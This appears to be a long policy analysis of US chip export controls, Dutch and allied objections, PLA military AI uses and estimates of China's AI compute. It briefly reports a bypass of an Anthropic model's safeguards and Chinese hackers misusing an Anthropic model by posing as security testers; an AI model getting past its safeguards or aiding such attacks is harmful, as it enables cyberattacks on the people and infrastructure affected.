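In 2023 the Dutch government accepted a security case for its own export controls. In a letter to parliament that March, the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said national and international security required licences for more chipmaking equipment. She gave three aims: keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as foreign weapons, avoiding strategic dependence on others, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. The letter named neither China nor ASML. The government began requiring licences for the more advanced DUV immersion machines that September and has tightened the rules several times since.

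The Dutch government's objection to the MATCH Act is mainly about who decides on export controls. Stan's *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026) reports that the current trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far". He added that if Congress passed it, the Netherlands would ask the Trump administration not to enforce it. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) that Sjoerdsma opposed foreign measures that undermined Dutch sovereignty, particularly over national security. Ten Dutch lawmakers proposed a motion warning that the bill could harm European countries' national security interests as well as their chip industries.

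This objection fits the security-only argument better than that argument's American supporters might like. Under that argument, each state should judge by its own chance of war, and the Netherlands is in the position of the second country in the worked example, which modest retaliation could leave worse off. After the Dutch government took powers over the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, China retaliated in October 2025 by blocking exports from the company's Chinese plant, and European carmakers warned that they would run out of parts.

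The United States also has a claim, however. Cymer makes its light sources in California, and if the US government may block the sale of a part to China, it may also block the sale of that part for use in a machine going to China. The Dutch complaint is most persuasive when the American share of a machine is tiny, because the US government is then mostly controlling Dutch work.

Other European governments have taken the Dutch side. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, won support from President Emmanuel Macron in Paris. Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and said existing rules made it unnecessary, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). He also objected on economic rather than security grounds, saying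 Europe must be able to decide its own economic future.

The Dutch parliament made a security argument that American lawmakers might find harder to dismiss. It warned Congress in a letter that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The bill could do this by reducing the sales that fund ASML's research. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and the investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the bill threatened €5 billion to €7 billion of sales, compared with total sales of €32.7 billion in 2025. But Morningstar also thought demand was strong enough for ASML to sell most of those machines to other customers. The research budget would then be fairly safe, at least while the AI boom lasts.

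A ban could also erode the lead by giving Chinese toolmakers a protected market, an effect Triolo attributes to earlier controls. Egan and Nie reply that sales help those toolmakers too, because Chinese engineers learn from imported machines and the foreign staff who service them. ASML also has a new reason to replace its American parts, although designing a new light source would take years.

### What the older machines can make

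Jetten's claim that the bill is unnecessary depends partly on what China can do with the machines it can buy under existing rules. The bill covers immersion machines of any performance, so one could also object that it would ban some that can't make AI chips. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres examined these machines in *The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington.

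DUV light is too coarse to print the smallest features of an AI chip in one pass. A factory can get finer lines by exposing the same layer two to four times with different patterns, a technique called multi-patterning. Immersion machines are better suited to it than older DUV models because a layer of water between the lens and the silicon wafer sharpens the image. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without owning an EUV machine.

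Fedasiuk and Torres then estimate how much China could produce. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines of the relevant type in 2024. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 per cent of its DUV sales, so they probably received about 90. Each machine could make at most about 2.4 million passes over wafers a year. An advanced chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, or very roughly 100 passes once the factory repeats the difficult ones. Ninety machines could therefore process about 2 million wafers a year (90 × 2.4 million ÷ 100), and the report's own estimate is several million. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon in its AI processors. Even at the lower estimate, Huawei could meet that target with an average of less than one working die per wafer.

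These figures are upper limits because they assume that the machines never stop and make only advanced chips, although Chinese factories also need the machines for ordinary ones. SMIC's 5-nanometre process may also yield as few as 20 working chips in 100, and it costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's. Memory and packaging limit Huawei's output too, and most of the AI processors it shipped in 2025 contained dies that TSMC had made earlier. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate China's total capacity at only 1 or 2 per cent of the American-led chip industry's.

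Still, DUV immersion machines clearly can make AI chips, so the objection can hold only for particular models of machine. Fedasiuk and Torres propose a narrower rule than the bill's, which would control machines by measured performance and leave the least capable ones alone. They also want the United States to exhaust diplomacy before extending its rules to Dutch machines. But a performance limit would be hard to set, since by their account SMIC has used a machine designed for 28-nanometre chips to make 7-nanometre ones.

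Their estimate also weakens the case for the bill's ban on new sales. If the machines China already owns can meet Huawei's target, that ban would change little for several years. China has several hundred DUV machines, although Brian Mast, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman, said in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that "without these tools, China can't make their own chips". The bill's ban on servicing could have an effect sooner, because the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months and ASML often does it on site in China. Egan and Nie report that experts think China would struggle to keep its machines running without such help.

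The American and Dutch governments therefore disagree partly about facts. They could learn more about how many AI chips China's current machines can make and how quickly those machines would fail without ASML's engineers. If the machines can make few chips and would fail slowly, the bill would do little for anyone's security. But better evidence wouldn't settle who should decide, because a Dutch minister could accept every number in the American Enterprise Institute's report and still want the Dutch government to make the decision.

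### Limits on what allies can buy

While asking allies to withhold machines from China, the United States also moved to limit the computing power some of them could import. The AI Diffusion Rule, which never took effect, put 18 close allies and partners in its top tier, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and the Netherlands. Countries under arms embargoes would have got almost nothing, and most others would have faced caps on the computing power they could import. The Philippines was in this middle group despite being a frontline state, and so were two NATO members, Poland and Portugal.

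The limits on Anthropic's models went further. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. In *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey write that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June let certain "trusted partners", and Anthropic's own foreign employees, use Mythos, the more specialised model. Foreign users got Fable back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

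The order was reportedly issued after the discovery of a way around the models' safeguards, which could have given any user access to their hacking abilities. That is a serious danger, and Chinese state hackers had already used an Anthropic model in 2025 by pretending to be security testers. But the order treated a Japanese power company the same as a Chinese one. It mainly affected Americans, allies and neutral countries, because Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-owned companies. Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone else might switch off overnight.

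Thailand has been a US treaty ally since 1954 and hosts Cobra Gold, one of the largest military exercises in Asia. Yet the November 2026 rule requires a chip licence for Thailand and four other countries.

Of the three measures, the licence requirement for Thailand is the easiest to reconcile with shared defence. A chip that goes from Bangkok to a Chinese data centre helps the PLA as much as one sold there directly, whatever treaty Thailand has signed. The requirement also lets honest buyers get chips, if officials process the applications quickly. The Diffusion Rule's caps are harder to defend, because they limited how much compute most countries could import even where nobody suspected smuggling. In Gowa's terms, an ally's use of American chips is a security benefit, which a cap reduces. The Biden administration could reply that the caps kept the largest AI clusters in places where the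 United States could protect them.

The first version of the Anthropic order is the hardest to reconcile with a common defence against China. It may have been justified as an emergency measure against misuse by anyone, but that is a separate argument, under which allied citizens are a risk to manage. Woodward and Rogoyski think access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence. If they are right, taking these models away from Japan or Taiwan, even for three weeks, could make either country easier for China to attack.

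Withholding American AI also gives allies a reason to look elsewhere. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. European governments paid for their own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Most countries can't afford to do the same for AI, but they can download Chinese models. In *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, Saif Khan, a former American official, told Axios that much of the world would now probably lean at least slightly towards Chinese models over the best American ones. The Chinese models are weaker, however. In a British and American test in July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

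### Sharing the cost

Egan and Nie support the MATCH Act but think the United States should give something up as well. They call it "a hard ask" to expect allied companies to forgo Chinese sales while American companies sell chips there. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill attached to the defence bill, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban would change little at first, because current rules already block those sales and the bill seems not to cover the H200. A Dutch minister could still object that Nvidia may sell China a finished AI chip while ASML may not sell it a machine for making one.

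Egan and Nie are less convincing when they argue that relations with allies have survived major shocks and will probably survive this one. Earlier shocks may have left those relations weaker. The act also reaches beyond the Netherlands to Japan's Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, and Japan is already suffering Chinese retaliation.

Sojun Park, a researcher at MIT, makes a more general proposal in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026). Park argues that the controls cost some allied economies much more than others, and that the United States must acknowledge and offset the difference if it wants the system to last. The worked example shows why compensation could benefit both sides. Suppose the country that is unlikely to fight would gain 0.05 units from restricting but lose 0.10 to retaliation. It would be 0.05 worse off overall, so it has no reason of its own to act.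 But its restriction is worth 0.35 to the country that is likely to fight, so compensation worth anything between 0.05 and 0.35 would leave both better off than no restriction at all.

The MATCH Act includes a threat to allies, but its original text only required officials to assess incentives for them and set aside no money. Compensating ASML for lost sales might not cost much if Morningstar is right about demand. Retaliation is harder to insure against because China could target carmakers or magnet buyers that have nothing to do with lithography. Shared stockpiles of rare earths would therefore probably help the Netherlands or Japan more than payments to their toolmakers. Dividing the cost would also be difficult, because Japan, Taiwan, Australia and the United States would all be safer if ASML sold China less, but each would prefer that the others paid.

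The United States could also offer allies guaranteed access to the best AI models, which Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate. A promise that the Netherlands would keep this access in a crisis, in return for tighter limits on ASML, would address two complaints. After June 2026, the promise would need to bind future administrations, perhaps through a treaty or a law.

The nearest thing to a common framework is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to build an American-led supply chain for AI and chips that relies less on China. Its first summit, in December 2025, brought in Japan, South Korea, Australia, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. In mid-2026, while the AI industry was still dealing with the effects of the Anthropic order, the official in charge of the initiative, Jacob Helberg, announced that 35 countries had signed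 its "Declaration on AI Opportunity". He also dismissed attempts to build national AI infrastructure as "backward and counterproductive".

Signing a declaration doesn't compensate anyone for lost sales or guarantee access to a model. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister who was at the mid-2026 event, told Axios that his country still wanted "strategic autonomy", and that it was too early to tell how decisions like the Anthropic order would affect America's influence. Taking part doesn't exempt a country from American controls either. Singapore attended the first summit, and eleven months later the United States put it on the same chip-licensing list as Thailand.

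## Would better AI help China in a war, and how soon?

The security-only argument assumes that more advanced AI would make the PLA stronger in a war over Taiwan. But military AI programs need very different amounts of computing power. One that spots ships in photographs may be small enough to run on a drone, while one that makes thousands of hacking attempts at once needs a data centre. US export controls limit data-centre chips, so they can weaken the PLA only where it needs those chips to train a model or to run one during the fighting. The entries in this table are rough judgements.

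| Military use | Advanced chips for training | Advanced chips during the war |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ships and aircraft | Helpful, often not essential | Useful for combining data, not needed on drones |
| Command decisions | Needed for the best language models | A few for each headquarters |
| Drone swarms | Helpful for simulated practice | Rarely needed on the drones |
| Cyberattack | Needed for the best models | Needed in large numbers, in data centres |
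| Weapons research | Helpful | Little effect, because new weapons take years |

### What the PLA has asked for

The most detailed public evidence of what the PLA wants from AI comes from its own tenders. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a small OpenAI model to pick out the AI-related requests from a larger collection, translated them with the same model, and then read a large subset themselves. They defined AI broadly enough to include data storage, robots and autonomous vehicles.

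PLA units wanted software to track ships, recognise submarines by their sound, forecast political unrest and produce fake videos. One asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most requests had fairly small budgets, and many had deadlines of only three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting. The researchers found no requests for major weapons.

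They didn't count the requests for each task, because some covered several tasks and others gave too little detail. They also didn't say how often the requests mentioned DeepSeek or American chips. A later article by McFaul and Bresnick, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, reported hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

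The individual chip orders that McFaul and Bresnick describe are small. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, the chip that preceded the H200. In July 2024 another unit wanted to rent 10 million core hours, about a year's use of 1,100 ordinary processor cores, on a supercomputer where Nvidia chips were also available. McFaul and Bresnick don't estimate how much American hardware the PLA uses in total.

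A request shows that somebody in the PLA wanted a system, but not that a company delivered it, that it worked or that combat units have it. Another CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. Those notices show that the PLA went on to choose a supplier, but not how well the systems perform. The public documents could also understate the PLA's progress, since they leave out everything classified.

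### Finding ships, submarines and aircraft

The PLA doesn't need AI to aim missiles at Kadena air base, because the base is at a fixed location. Ships are harder to hit because they move. An hour after a satellite photographs a ship travelling at 30 knots, it could be anywhere within about 56 kilometres of that spot, an area of nearly 10,000 square kilometres. If software recognised the ship and passed its position to a missile unit within ten minutes, the area would be only about 270 square kilometres.

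The PLA could use this help. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS report on Chinese military weaknesses, predicts that the PLA will have serious trouble with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding and striking targets not planned in advance. The report also calls submarine warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles' heel".

Bresnick pointed out that recognising a ship in a picture doesn't necessarily take advanced chips. A finished recognition program can run on a small processor. Combining radar, radio and satellite data from many sensors takes more computing power. A data centre in China could do this, but only if its links to the sensors and missile units survived.

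For submarines, the PLA requested software to pick out targets in sonar data and projects to map the ocean's background noise. Probasco and colleagues say the noise maps need so much data and computing power that some units made separate requests for them. But sensors may be a bigger obstacle than chips, because software can't recover sounds the sensors didn't pick up.

AI can also help the side that is hiding. *Military Deception* (2019), from the American defence research institute RAND, suggested that AI might be more useful for misleading an enemy than for finding one. US and Japanese forces could use decoys and false radio signals, and a Chinese program trained on peacetime images might mistake them for real ships.

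### Faster command decisions

Chinese military writers seem especially interested in using AI for command. Of the Chinese articles covered in a review published by NDU Press (2025), 40 discussed military decision-making, compared with 27 on unmanned weapons and 10 on battlefield awareness. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision-support software partly because it doubts the judgement of its own officers. Such software could summarise intelligence, rank targets and suggest plans.

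Training the best language models takes thousands of advanced chips, but a headquarters would only need to run a trained model, which takes far fewer. The laboratory that ordered the H100s wanted to run a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on two H100s, which together hold 160. Storing each weight in half a byte would shrink the model to 35 gigabytes, small enough for one chip, with some loss of accuracy. A headquarters could run a model like this on a single server, and export controls are unlikely to stop the PLA from getting one.

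Other command problems have little to do with computing. PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, and Jones and colleagues warn that this could cause confusion and slow reactions in combat. Software that drafts plans quickly saves little time if the two officers then argue about them at length. The PLA has also purged many of its operational commanders.

### Drone swarms

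With AI, one operator could direct many drones, so a country could use far more of them than it has pilots. RAND's January 2026 report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* examines whether this would favour quantity over quality. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the report uses a mathematical model from the First World War, under which 950 cheap drones beat a force of better ones.

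The best-known model of this kind comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. If every unit on each side can shoot at every unit on the other, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Two hundred drones would therefore match 100 that were each four times as effective. This would favor China, which has a much larger manufacturing industry.

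The controls on data-centre chips do little to stop such a swarm, because the drones carry small processors. Developers might still want advanced chips to train a swarm by trial and error in a simulation, a method that at least one PLA request mentioned. Distance may be a bigger limit than the chip controls. Taiwan is about 130 kilometres from the mainland at the closest point, too far for most of the small drones common in Ukraine, so China would need larger drones, or ships to carry the small ones.

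### Cyberattack

CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) predicts that Chinese AI will affect American security soonest through cyberattacks. The attackers would run their models in data centres in China, where batteries and jamming wouldn't limit them, and could start using a new model within days of its release. In a war they might try to cut off power and water to air bases, or disrupt the ports and railways that move ammunition. More advanced chips would give them better models and let them run more copies at once.

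The PLA is already trying out AI for cyber operations. McFaul and Bresnick found that in March 2025 a PLA unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training system that used DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) describes a report by two US House committees, which found that people linked to a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the Chinese AI company Zhipu, most recently in August.

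The effect in a war is harder to judge. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission in April that AI could greatly increase the number of targets China can attack, but that the risk was so far "more hypothetical than realized". He said the attackers in the 2025 Chinese campaign that misused Anthropic's models relied on ordinary techniques and used the AI to try many of them. Chinese models have improved since April, and in July Kimi K3 got about halfway through the simulated network attack on its own.

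Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, but Lohn points out that installing the repairs is slow, and attackers can study each repair to learn what it fixes. He thinks it isn't yet clear which side will gain more. China's hackers were already capable without AI, and its Volt Typhoon group was breaking into American infrastructure before ChatGPT existed.

### Weapons research

The PLA laboratory wanted its H100s to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. Such models could help engineers design stealthier aircraft, or missiles that can tell a ship from a decoy. Advanced chips help with this work, although weapons designers have long run simulations on ordinary supercomputers. The PLA would still have to build, test and mass-produce any new weapon, so better AI research tools in 2026 would probably add little to its arsenal before the 2030s.

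### Evidence from wars and war games

One of the few estimates of what AI adds in combat comes from Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The software takes over when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and it uses small models that run on cheap chips. Limits on H200s therefore wouldn't stop the PLA from getting the same benefit.

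Better evidence for larger systems comes from the US Army. Probasco reported in 2024 that a targeting team of about 20 people, using software that grew out of Project Maven, could match a team of about 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison drew on exercises, in which nobody attacked the team's communications.

The 2026 war in Iran is the most recent case. *Red Lines* says that Anthropic's models reportedly helped with targeting as US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Nobody has published an estimate of how many they would have struck without the models. American planners also had years to study Iranian targets before the war, and US forces faced much weaker air defences than they would near Taiwan.

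War games of a Taiwan conflict put more weight on weapons and bases than on AI. In the best-known public series, *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), CSIS ran 24 games of a Chinese invasion set in 2026. China usually failed to take the island, but the United States lost many ships and aircraft, and Chinese missiles hit most of those aircraft on the ground. The United States used up its long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week, and it couldn't fight effectively without its bases in Japan. In a later CSIS series on a blockade, the results depended heavily on Taiwan's fuel stocks and on whether merchant ships could get through.

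These games didn't compare runs with better and worse Chinese AI, so they don't show that AI is unimportant. They do suggest where it could change the result. For example, if the PLA could reliably find American submarines, it would lose fewer of the ships carrying its troops. But it would still need the ships, and China has been strengthening its forces in ways that don't depend on advanced AI chips. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) reports that China has adapted civilian ferries to launch armoured vehicles, protected dozens of its air bases against attack and rapidly expanded its missile forces.

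The worked example assumed that restricting Chinese AI would reduce the harm of a war by 5 per cent. Neither the wars nor the war games show whether the true figure is 1 per cent or 20.

### A war in 2027 or in 2035

US intelligence agencies believe that Xi told the PLA to be ready for an operation against Taiwan by 2027. In December 2024, Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, said new chip controls wouldn't stop technologies due by 2027. She said the controls were probably aimed mainly at "capabilities that would be ready in 2035" (*China AI military use spurs latest U.S. chip export controls, analysts say*, Defense Priorities, 2024).

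She is probably right about ships, missiles and underwater sensors. The PLA must already have designed most of those it could use in 2027, so chips bought now won't change them much.

The military can adopt software faster than new weapons. Kavanagh spoke a month before DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, and the Anhui unit published its request only two months after that release. AI progress has also sped up. *Red Lines*, using data up to April 2026, found that the Chinese models it examined needed human guidance for complex attacks, and predicted that they would stop needing it within the year. Kimi K3's result in July suggests that they were well on the way. A Chinese company that received a large shipment of chips this winter could train a new model by the summer, and PLA hackers could use it in 2027. So chip restrictions could affect cyberattacks and intelligence analysis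 in a war as early as 2027, even if they didn't affect new weapons until the 2030s.

Fast progress also weakens the controls by reducing the computing power needed for any given task. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the price of running a model fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (word fragments) between November 2022 and October 2024. If the PLA only needs software good enough to translate intercepted messages, restrictions on the best chips will delay it briefly at most. Their effect lasts longer where the PLA has to beat an opponent whose AI is also improving, as in cyberattack.

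### If AI speeds up its own development

A short delay could matter much more if AI systems begin to improve themselves recursively. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He reasoned that a few months might then separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones.

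Suppose that AI's capability doubles every twelve months and China is six months behind. American models are then about 1.4 times as capable as Chinese ones. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to two months, the same six-month lead would make them eight times as capable. (Nobody can measure capability this neatly, so the numbers only show how the argument works.)

Aschenbrenner thought the resulting military advantage could overcome even nuclear deterrents. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that a state with such an advantage might replace the present system of independent powers with one it dominates. If that is possible, delaying Chinese AI by even a few months could matter more than anything in the CSIS war games. But the paper also considers a race for this advantage profoundly dangerous, partly because the United States might not win it.

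How fast AI would improve itself is still uncertain. In the mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the speed depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, how much of the research AI can do alone and how quickly further progress gets harder. None of these has been measured directly, so the paper uses a range of values. The model also includes improvements spreading from one developer to another. The more easily Chinese companies could copy American advances, the less a lead in self-improvement would be worth.

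Even a fast improvement in AI might not decide a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who argue that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. A far better AI could design those weapons and plan their use, but a country would still have to build them. The paper adds that a country about to fall behind might resort to sabotage or even missile strikes before its rival's advantage was complete.

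### From a better model to a stronger force

Armed forces are slow to adopt new software. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, published in June 2026, argues that the American lead of a few months over open Chinese models is almost meaningless militarily, because putting AI into service takes years. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of RAND likewise treat bringing AI into national security organisations as a separate race from inventing it.

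Taiwan makes the world's best chips, but Chao and Bresnick (2026) point out in *Taiwan's Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense* that its military has barely begun to adopt AI. In China, defence experts cited in CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* worry that the PLA trails the US military in putting AI into service and can't guarantee the security of its networks.

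The objection is a good reason not to judge armies by their countries' best models. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind American ones, but US forces take five years to put a new model into service and the PLA takes three. American troops would be using five-year-old models, while Chinese troops would have the equivalent of American models from three and a half years ago, putting them a year and a half ahead.

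Slow adoption delays the effect of restrictions but doesn't cancel it. If chip controls set Chinese developers back another year, the models in PLA units would also be a year further behind. The effect would take three years to reach those units, so controls that began to slow developers now would make little difference to them in a war before about 2030. PLA hackers, who might adopt a new model in weeks, would be affected much sooner. US forces would gain as much on the PLA by cutting their own adoption time from five years to four as they would from a year's delay to Chinese models, and doing so wouldn't give China a reason to cut off rare earth exports to other countries.

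## How far restrictions hold back Chinese AI

Premise 3 of the security-only argument is that restrictions would leave China with less or worse AI by the time a war came. Supporters of the controls often note that Huawei makes only 1 or 2 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States. Opponents answer that the best Chinese model is about three months behind the best American one. Both figures are roughly right, but neither measures how much computing power Chinese companies can use, which also includes the chips they import, smuggle and rent.

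Global totals are just as easy to misread. American companies designed the chips that supplied 96 per cent of the world's AI compute in late 2025, according to a Stanford University figure in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that only 72 per cent of the compute shipped since 2022 is in the United States, and about 10 per cent is in China. Most of the AI compute in China must therefore come from American-designed chips.

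Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, which measure how many 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second relative to Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. An H200 counts as one because it differs from the H100 mainly in its memory, and a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this unit but warns that it leaves out some factors that affect performance. For example, a chip with slow memory can spend much of its time waiting for data.

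### How many AI chips China makes

Feith gave the Senate an estimate of 2026 AI chip production from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The estimate was 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the United States, including chips TSMC makes in Taiwan for American companies, and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. The B300 is a later Blackwell chip. If it counts as about 2.5 H100s, the American total is roughly 17 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's is 155,000 to 400,000.

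*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025. In December of that year, McGuire calculated that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and he expected it to be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. He then estimated each company's total computing power by multiplying its chips' performance by the number he thought it could make. Even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which he considered very generous, its total would fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent.

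The 17-fold figure may already be out of date, since Huawei presented a faster schedule in September 2026. But the gap in total output is still large. That month, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's production was about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and they didn't expect Huawei to catch up by 2030. China has other AI chip designers, so its national output is somewhat higher.

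Memory seems to have been one of the main limits on Huawei's chip production. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could have obtained up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 of its best chips, which use two each. SemiAnalysis expected it to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it couldn't get enough high-bandwidth memory, which the United States had restricted in December 2024.

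### How much compute Chinese companies can use

The most detailed estimate of smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and models. It found that smugglers had probably brought chips with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the compute in China at the time.

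Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates, giving more weight to the first. For the first, it added up the chips reported missing or diverted in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

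The range is wide mostly because no one knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of it, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but it allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Nearly 90 per cent of the chips in the allegations come from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Super Micro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the Commerce Department blacklisted in November 2026. If one more operation of that size went undetected, the true total could be much higher.

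Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If a data centre needs very roughly 1.5 kilowatts for each H100 and 2 for each B200, this would be between 1 million and 1.9 million H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of chips. That is more than Epoch AI's middle estimate, but it may include chips that arrived in 2026. SemiAnalysis, which published the article, keeps part of its data for paying customers.

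Rented compute is harder to count. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, put it at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out three weeks before the American rule on remote access.

| Compute | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production | 155,000–400,000 | 2026 |
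| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | About 1.2 million | Total to end of 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | Total to end of 2025 |
| Compute rented abroad | About 1 million | 2026 |
| American companies' production | About 17 million | 2026 |

(The figure for legal imports and Chinese-made chips follows from Epoch AI's statement that the 300,000 allegedly diverted chips equal about a quarter of them.)

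China therefore had nearly 2 million H100-equivalents at home at the end of 2025, several times what Huawei will make this year. America's estimated lead in total compute is also much smaller than its lead in production. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the lead in total compute at about seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one.

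China's own government is responsible for part of the shortage. In November, about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for its approval. By the Institute for Progress's estimate, they would provide more compute than Huawei's entire 2026 production.

### What tighter controls could change

Rhodium Group's two scenarios show how much policy could change China's share of compute. One allows renting through American companies, and the other has strict controls. Without a change in policy, Rhodium expected the United States to have 6 times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese firms could use. The table converts Rhodium's ratios into the compute China would have for every 100 units in the United States.

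| | 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese chip production | 2030, fast Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 14 | 20 | 33 |
| Strict controls | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Reduction from strict controls | 42% | 71% | 40% |

In 2027 the result depends mainly on smuggling, rental and H200 sales, because Chinese factories can't expand much by then. By 2030 it depends most on Chinese production. Strict controls would still cut China's compute by 40 per cent or more in each column, assuming American capacity is the same either way. But the 2030 reduction would disappear if, as Huang argues, the controls themselves caused the faster production.

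These scenarios also assume that the US government enforces its rules. Rhodium Group thinks a muddle between the two is more likely than either, because fear of Chinese retaliation keeps the Trump administration from committing to one policy. Even the looser scenario assumes that the government closes existing loopholes, which may be why it leaves China with less compute in 2027 (14 units) than carrying on as before (17).

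### How far behind the models are

The best Chinese model that anyone can download is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that it was 93 days behind the best public American models on 3 December 2026. He counted from when a public closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, first reached Kimi's score of 337 on an index that combines many tests. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing until a better open model comes out. American companies may have reached that score earlier with models they hadn't released.

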